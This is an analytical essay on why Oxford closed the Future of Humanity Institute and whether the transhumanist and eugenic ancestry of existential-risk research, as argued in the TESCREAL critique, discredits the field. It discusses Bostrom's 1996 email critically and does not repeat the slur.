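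| Different standards of academic work | Niel Bowerman, its former assistant director | Why the faculty accepted FHI for fifteen years |
| Damage from FTX and the email | Ough and a former member of staff | The freeze, which came first |

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. According to Sandberg, it took 308 emails before FHI could use a small grant that the donor and the university had already approved. In 2020, Jan Kulveit's group at FHI was forecasting the spread of COVID-19, and a donor offered to pay for forecasts covering the whole world. The expansion never happened because some of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, which made it too difficult for the university to accept.

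Ó hÉigeartaigh had been responsible for FHI's relations with the faculty. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought that Bostrom's handling of the relationship was probably the biggest cause of the outcome, though he also said that Oxford had behaved very badly at times. Some of FHI's offences were trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without filling in risk assessments, and FHI once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's forgotten SIM card.

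In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom as a thinker but criticized him for delegating badly, communicating too little with his staff, and putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that this set the institute back by about a year. The letter cannot have caused the freeze, but the habits it describes began before it was written. Sandberg partly agrees with the letter. He admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal structure too long as it grew.

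Bowerman thought that the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals that other philosophers would cite, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". By then, according to Ough, FHI was bigger than its host and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Cremer told Ough that much of FHI's work was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. Seth Baum, who disagrees with Bostrom's picture of AI, said that FHI had backed up its fame with significant research.

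GPI closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. Until then, it had seemed to support the view that style mattered more than subject. It studied many of the same questions as FHI in the same faculty, but its papers looked more like ordinary philosophy and economics, and when Ough wrote his accounts he could point to it as the institute that had survived. GPI's closure notice gives no reason, so it is unclear whether it ran into the same trouble as FHI, lost its funding or simply finished.

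The university has said very little about the closure. Its statement, which Ough received and the Oxford Times printed, began "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" and went on to say that "the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute". It added that FHI had made an "important contribution to this emerging field", which researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue. Bostrom gives a more specific reason, that the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He says he asked whether the email had influenced the decision and the university said it had not.

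The faculty never made public its reasons for the freeze, which could have concerned staff, administration, money or the research itself, according to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Nearly all of Ough's best-informed witnesses worked for FHI, and the chair of the faculty declined to speak to him. His magazine article appeared in *Asterisk*, which discloses that it receives funding from Open Philanthropy.

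The conflict over administration was already serious in 2020, before FTX collapsed or Bostrom published the email, so the two scandals cannot explain the freeze. But they may have made the faculty less willing to end it, and they left FHI with fewer allies when it needed a new home. In 2019, FHI's staff had made a list of things that might destroy the institute, and several people suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

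### Where the people and projects went

The Centre for the Governance of AI, FHI's most direct successor, still works on how societies should manage AI. Other alumni went to AI companies, government agencies and think tanks. Some of FHI's junior researchers had already taken temporary government posts to advise on technology policy. Jan Leike, who spent a period at FHI, later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between its answers. Developers of all the major language models came to use this method. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

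FHI's older staff scattered. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Eric Drexler continues to write about AI governance. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where he can study nearly as wide a range of subjects as before. According to Ough's book, in 2025 Ord was at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and also employs MacAskill, but Ough's magazine article places Ord at the Oxford Martin School.

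Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab, also in the Faculty of Philosophy, with entirely new staff and much more emphasis on classical philosophy. GPI's researchers left a large body of work, including the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), and published their research agendas for others to continue.

Bostrom told The Guardian that he resigned from Oxford after the closure (*Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*). He became principal researcher at the small Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and in 2024 published *Deep Utopia*, about what people would live for if superintelligence solved their practical problems. He told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia" and that the book might be his last, because advanced AI was coming soon and books take years. He said he would write shorter projects instead, and his 2026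 paper on when to launch superintelligence is an example.

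## Does the transhumanist origin discredit the field?

Some critics distrust existential-risk research because transhumanists helped to start it. The best-known are Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They and others have published several versions of the criticism, which together amount to this argument:

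1. The people who founded transhumanist groups also founded the risk institutes.
2. Transhumanist values still set the institutes' agenda.
3. Transhumanism descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children.
4. We should therefore distrust the field's conclusions, or at least its influence.

The claims are fairly independent. Transhumanist values could dominate the institutes even if transhumanism had nothing to do with eugenics, and a field can be right about a danger and still have too much influence over government policy.

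### Three versions of the criticism

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their paper on it in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence), cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), the rationalism of Yudkowsky's followers, effective altruism and longtermism. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports about who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They found that the seven movements share an ancestry and overlapping membership, visions of both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and very rich supporters.

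Gebru and Torres conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, though they accept that many people working on it do not hold such views. However, there is some evidence that people would have pursued AGI without these ideologies. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which also opposes the goal, cites a 1955 text by the computer scientist John McCarthy and colleagues as an early statement of it. That was two years before Julian Huxley's essay on transhumanism. Companies also hope to make money from AGI. The ideologies did not create the goal, though they may help to explain why particular donors and founders took it up.

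Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the field's transhumanist origin. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays with known diagnoses. But nobody can write a complete test for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can establish that it is safe. Gebru and Torres recommend building well-defined systems for limited purposes. In 2019 Eric Drexler, who had spoken at the first Extropian conference, similarly argued for many AI services instead of one general agent.

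In *Effective Altruism*, a working paper she wrote as a doctoral student in Antwerp, Gleiberman (2023) calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, the Extropians' politics had become a liability by the late 1990s. In 2002 James Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and share them fairly. Others began to present the technologies as charity. The Singularity Institute asked donors in 2002 whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for a cure for ageing, argued that over 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young, so curing ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry.

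According to Gleiberman, this still sounded like salesmanship, so transhumanists turned to warnings. She calls the tactic "inoculation", or admitting a project's faults to protect it from attack. Effective altruists, she says, then attracted newcomers by promoting malaria nets and later turned their attention to the far future.

Gleiberman shows convincingly that the goals are similar, and that transhumanists were counting lives saved per dollar several years before Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. But her Trojan horse theory also requires that they planned to use poverty as bait. They started from Peter Singer's argument about poverty, and Ord's earlier writing on enhancement with Bostrom does not show that he had such a plan. Letters or minutes from around 2009 could settle the matter, but Gleiberman relies mostly on published texts. Her idea of inoculation also makes the theory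 hard to refute, because it counts transhumanists' warnings against AI as promotion, as well as their praise.

She quotes Nate Soares of the former Singularity Institute, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. But in 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book demanding an international halt to work on superintelligence. He may still want AGI to be built eventually, so she could be right about his goal, but it is hard to see how campaigning to stop the technology serves as cover for building it.

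Harper (2021) makes a more modest claim in *Elites Against Extinction*, asking only that researchers face their field's history. Harper, who teaches environmental studies, was writing in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* about *X-Risk*, a history of the idea of human extinction by Thomas Moynihan, whom he describes as FHI's informal historian. He objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages, although British eugenicists wrote a great deal about extinction between the wars. He does not think today's researchers are villains, and he calls an article in which Torres linked Bostrom's philosophy to genocide "rather hyperbolic". To refute Harper, somebody would have to show that the eugenicists' worries about extinction had no connection with the later ones.

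### The same founders, and the same values?

The claim about founders is true of the two oldest institutes, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both prominent transhumanists. Gleiberman lists FHI, the World Transhumanist Association, and Hughes and Bostrom's think tank as organisations meant to make transhumanism respectable. That description doesn't account for most of the people FHI hired, who had no known tie to the movement.

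The claim is weaker for the later institutes. Jaan Tallinn took his ideas about AI from Yudkowsky, but his co-founders Price, Rees and Tegmark had other backgrounds, as did Russell and the founders of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A critic can answer that the later institutes took ideas and money from the same sources as the earlier ones. That is partly right, but it is a claim about influence rather than about who founded the institutes.

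Whether transhumanist values still set the agenda depends on the project. A simple test is whether the work would be worth doing for someone who never wanted anybody to become posthuman. Preparing for pandemics clearly would be, and so would Russell's research on machines that let people switch them off. A plan for copying brains into software would not be, or would at least lose most of its point.

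Gleiberman looked at grants from Open Philanthropy, which gave about $8.3 million for Irina Conboy's research on reversing ageing and almost $3 million to a brain-mapping group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The grants fit her theory but do little to confirm it, because anyone who cares about dementia might approve of them as much as a transhumanist would.

Her better evidence is what some effective altruists count as a disaster. A 2020 post she quotes describes a "disappointing future" in which nothing particularly bad happens for millennia, but humanity never leaves the solar system or fills the universe with flourishing beings. The writer thought this would be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe, and possibly worse. This future closely resembles the comfortable one without posthumans that Bostrom described eighteen years earlier, though the post comes from a movement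 that does not call itself transhumanist.

Others in the field have opposed transhumanist aims. In its declaration of March 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which Gebru and Torres would include in the bundle's network because of Tallinn's support, opposed replacing people with AI. Hans Moravec had told the Extropians to look forward to that replacement. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's reply to Torres, says that it is not uncommon for effective altruists to accept the danger from AI while rejecting transhumanism. Brennan gives no figures, and Open Philanthropy helps to fund *Asterisk*, the magazine that published the reply. Still, the example of the Future of Life Institute shows that it is possible to accept the danger from AI and reject transhumanism.

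### Julian Huxley and the eugenicists

According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat the TESCREAL movements as the best example of this second wave.

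Huxley is the main link between the first wave and transhumanism. Globaia's digest of the paper says he developed transhumanism while president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. His essay came out slightly earlier, in 1957, but he had been a eugenicist for decades. Harper quotes him in 1934 on man as "the conscious trustee of Evolution". In a lecture two years later, Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it widely adopted eugenics. He also strongly and publicly opposed the Nazi programme and racial eugenics.

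Many of his contemporaries had the same fear. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from the high birth rate of the "less desirable members" of the population. The statistician Ronald Fisher asked in 1926 whether eugenics could stop civilisations from decaying. Charles Bond, a doctor, was the most brutal. In 1928 he compared the poor to cancer cells and said people should welcome the extinction of what he called the degenerate race.

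The transhumanists had other sources, such as Esfandiary and the free-market economists, but they adopted Huxley's word "transhumanism" and share his hope that people will take charge of their own evolution. In a passage Harper quotes, Moynihan calls "bioenhancement" the path to maturity and away from extinction.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the possible crunches, meaning the possibility that intelligence will decline because less intelligent people have more children. This is Haldane's fear almost unchanged. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that critics have called it eugenicist. Bostrom did not think the problem was urgent, because human evolution is so slow that other developments would make it irrelevant first. But he still included it, so the connection with the old eugenics goes beyond a shared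 word.

However, some of the scientists who warned about nuclear war were eugenicists too. Hermann Muller, who signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, wanted couples to choose sperm from men of outstanding ability. Huxley himself spoke at a mass meeting on nuclear weapons in New York soon after Hiroshima, where, according to Harper, he suggested dropping a few hundred atomic bombs on the polar regions to melt the ice and improve the climate. If such origins discredit Bostrom's share of existential-risk research, they also discredit a good part of the anti-nuclear tradition.

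### Is it eugenics if parents choose?

Modern transhumanists reject state control of reproduction. The Extropians wanted the state out of nearly everything, and the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ condemns both the coercion of the old eugenics programmes and their assumptions about race and class. Gebru and Torres acknowledge this difference, describing a second wave of eugenics in which individuals choose improvements for themselves, but they doubt that the old prejudices have gone.

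The disagreement is partly about what "eugenics" means. Transhumanism is not eugenics if the word means that a government decides who may have children, but some transhumanist proposals qualify if it means any deliberate attempt to improve inherited traits. A couple's decision to avoid passing on a fatal disease would also qualify under the second definition. Bostrom uses this distinction in *Apology for an Old Email*. He says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but adds that some bioethicists apply the term to genetic screening during fertility treatment, which is established practice in Britain and the United States. He favours wide parental choice, including some choices that would count as enhancement.

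Parental choice is worth worrying about even without a government behind it. If most parents choose the same traits, the population may change much as it would under an official programme, and people born without those traits may face more contempt and get less help. Insurers and clinics can pressure parents without any law. Somebody also has to decide which embryo is better, and Galton's followers made such judgements with great confidence and little evidence.

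Defenders of choice reply that parents want different things for their children and that nobody is declaring other people unfit to reproduce. They can add that the word "eugenics" is so damning mainly because governments sterilised and killed people, so applying it to a voluntary test condemns the test without showing that it is wrong.

Both sides are right about part of the history. Voluntary choice removes the coercion, which was the worst thing about the old eugenics, but it can leave in place the ranking of people by supposed worth, which was also wrong. Critics who make the charge of eugenics therefore need to argue it about a particular proposal, such as selecting embryos for intelligence, because the ancestry of transhumanism is not enough to establish it. Much of what transhumanists want, including cryonics, uploading and drugs that slow ageing, has no effect on heredity anyway.

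### Bostrom's email of 1996

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, joined a discussion on the Extropians' list about offensive communication. He wrote that he liked an "uncompromisingly objective way of speaking", and that a repugnant statement appealed to him more than a mild one as long as it was correct. His example was the claim that black people are more stupid than white people, and he added that he thought it was true.

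Ough reports that Bostrom went on to explain that, from what he had read, he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general. Bostrom said this did not mean that he disliked black people or thought it right to treat them badly. But he wrote that most people would hear the sentence as a statement of hatred, which he then spelled out using a racial slur.

The email was poorly reasoned as well as offensive. A difference between average test scores does not establish its cause, and schooling, nutrition and health all affect such scores. Nor can we infer anything about a particular person from it. The sentence Bostrom called true did not mention averages, an odd omission given that he was praising objectivity.

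Torres found the email in 2022, according to Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archives and published the email himself, with an apology dated 9 January 2023. Sandberg shared the apology on Twitter for him, on the same day according to Ough's book and two days later according to *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*. The email was then a little over 26 years old, so "Seventeen years later" in Ough's book must be a slip.

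Bostrom called the email disgusting and his use of the slur repulsive, and wrote that he had apologised on the list within 24 hours. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair because it leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave the question to others. He then discussed eugenics and listed his papers on enhancement.

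Many readers were dissatisfied with the apology. A commenter on *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* said that it seemed insincere because Bostrom never explained why he had written the email or what had changed his mind. The commenter could not tell whether he thought the email was wrong or only bad publicity. Others thought he should not have discussed eugenics in an apology for a racist remark. Effective altruists were divided. The titles collected in EA Forum's *Bostrom apology* include a call for him to step down as FHI's director and a complaint that criticising him stifles honest discussion.

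Bostrom also wrote in the apology that the email did not represent his views "then or now", but he did not explain why he had said plainly in 1996 that he thought the sentence was true. Perhaps he meant that he had never felt hatred, or that he had exaggerated to make a point. His refusal to discuss genetics left readers unsure how much of the claim he was taking back. It would be reasonable modesty in most settings, but he had been willing to pronounce on race and intelligence in 1996.

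The chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students that she was "appalled and upset", according to the encyclopaedia article *Nick Bostrom*. The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation, which cleared him in August 2023. He posted an extract from the decision beneath the apology. The university says in the extract that he has begun "a journey of deep and meaningful reflection".

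Ough writes that Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics motivated longtermism. Bostrom's email cannot show what motivated Toby Ord or Hilary Greaves. It is better evidence about Bostrom himself, and readers may fairly trust him less on which human traits count as improvements, a question he has written about a good deal, but it has no bearing on the age of the Earth or how often asteroids strike.

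### When an argument's origin matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. Galton and Fisher, who both supported eugenics, developed much of modern statistics. People who detest eugenics still use their methods because anyone can check the mathematics. Readers can likewise check the premises of Bostrom's calculation that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, and reject the premise about future lives if it seems wrong, without considering his ties to transhumanism.

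The field's transhumanist origin matters more when nobody can check its claims. Neither Bostrom's figure of at least 25 per cent for existential disaster nor Ord's one in six comes from a calculation that others can repeat. Anyone who accepts these figures is relying on Bostrom's or Ord's judgement, so it is sensible to ask what each of them hopes for, whom they talk to and who pays them. If the answers are worrying, the remedy is to get another estimate from somebody with different hopes.

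Many others have also assessed the danger from AI. Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had no transhumanist past, and each came to take the danger seriously after a long career in the field. Gebru does not accept them as independent. When Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023 and cited Bostrom, she said he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023).

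She has a point, because Bengio did not arrive at the idea on his own. But he was capable of finding a flaw in it, and he had a professional interest in finding one, because the warning concerned his own life's work. If agreeing with Bostrom about AI is enough to make someone a member of the bundle, no outsider can confirm the danger.

The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of advanced AI, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the label explains something here, since both men assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future, and that our descendants should spread to other stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly share assumptions about voting and free speech that would have seemed very strange to a medieval peasant. But Brennan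 thinks Torres often confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of everyone taking part in it.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that the "boosters and doomers" of AI have common origins. Many do, and knowing this helps a newcomer follow their arguments, but it is little help in predicting what any of them wants done. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is much closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen.

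Some transhumanists, including Hughes, reject the acronym as a label for themselves. Hughes spent years opposing the Extropians' politics, and the acronym groups him with them. Gleiberman reads his 2002 advice about government action as a plan for better publicity, but it is also what a social democrat would sincerely recommend.

### Influence, and the questions nobody asked

Critics who drop the claim that the field's conclusions are false can still object to its power. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres say billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle. That figure presumably includes investment in AI companies, since FHI received only about $20 million from its biggest donor. Combining that investment with the institutes' funding makes the institutes look far richer than they were, but it also reflects the critics' view that safety research and the AI industry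 are parts of one project.

Torres also worries about power, because people who expect a near-perfect future may think almost any sacrifice is justified to bring it about. Brennan replies that the alarming cases are mostly thought experiments, and that longtermists actually raise money, advise governments and talk to journalists, as every social movement does. Brennan adds that effective altruists condemned Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, and that their large funders spend money on poor people alive today as well as on future generations. This is a good answer to the suggestion that longtermists are planning atrocities, but a weaker one to the objection that a small group has so much influence over policy.

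The best reply from critics accused of the genetic fallacy is that origins can explain which questions researchers asked and which they ignored. Gleiberman borrows a version of this argument from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who in 2007 described how writers begin with "if" a technology arrives and soon slide into saying that governments must prepare for it now. Nordmann objected that officials have limited time, so each imagined danger they study displaces a problem that already exists. His objection is weaker for AI, which has advanced a great deal since he wrote, but it still applies to Drexler's runaway replicators.

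DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who thinks that a conversation guided by justice and representation would pay more attention to whom AI systems include and exclude. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* takes up the same problem without relying on claims about eugenics. It argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder to give well-founded answers about who gets to shape the goals of AI research and what makes a goal legitimate.

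The histories of the institutes partly support this rejoinder. Transhumanists led FHI, which began with enhancement high on its agenda, while CSER never had a programme on enhancement and studied the loss of species instead. Harper's complaint about the missing word in Moynihan's book is another example, since a historian with no connection to the field would probably have found it hard to leave out the eugenicists.

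But explaining why someone asked a question does not show that it was a bad question. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to a group that expected superintelligence, so they were thinking about it in the 1990s, when most academics would have been embarrassed to raise the subject. Although this background made them slow to study soil erosion, it also led them to study AI early.
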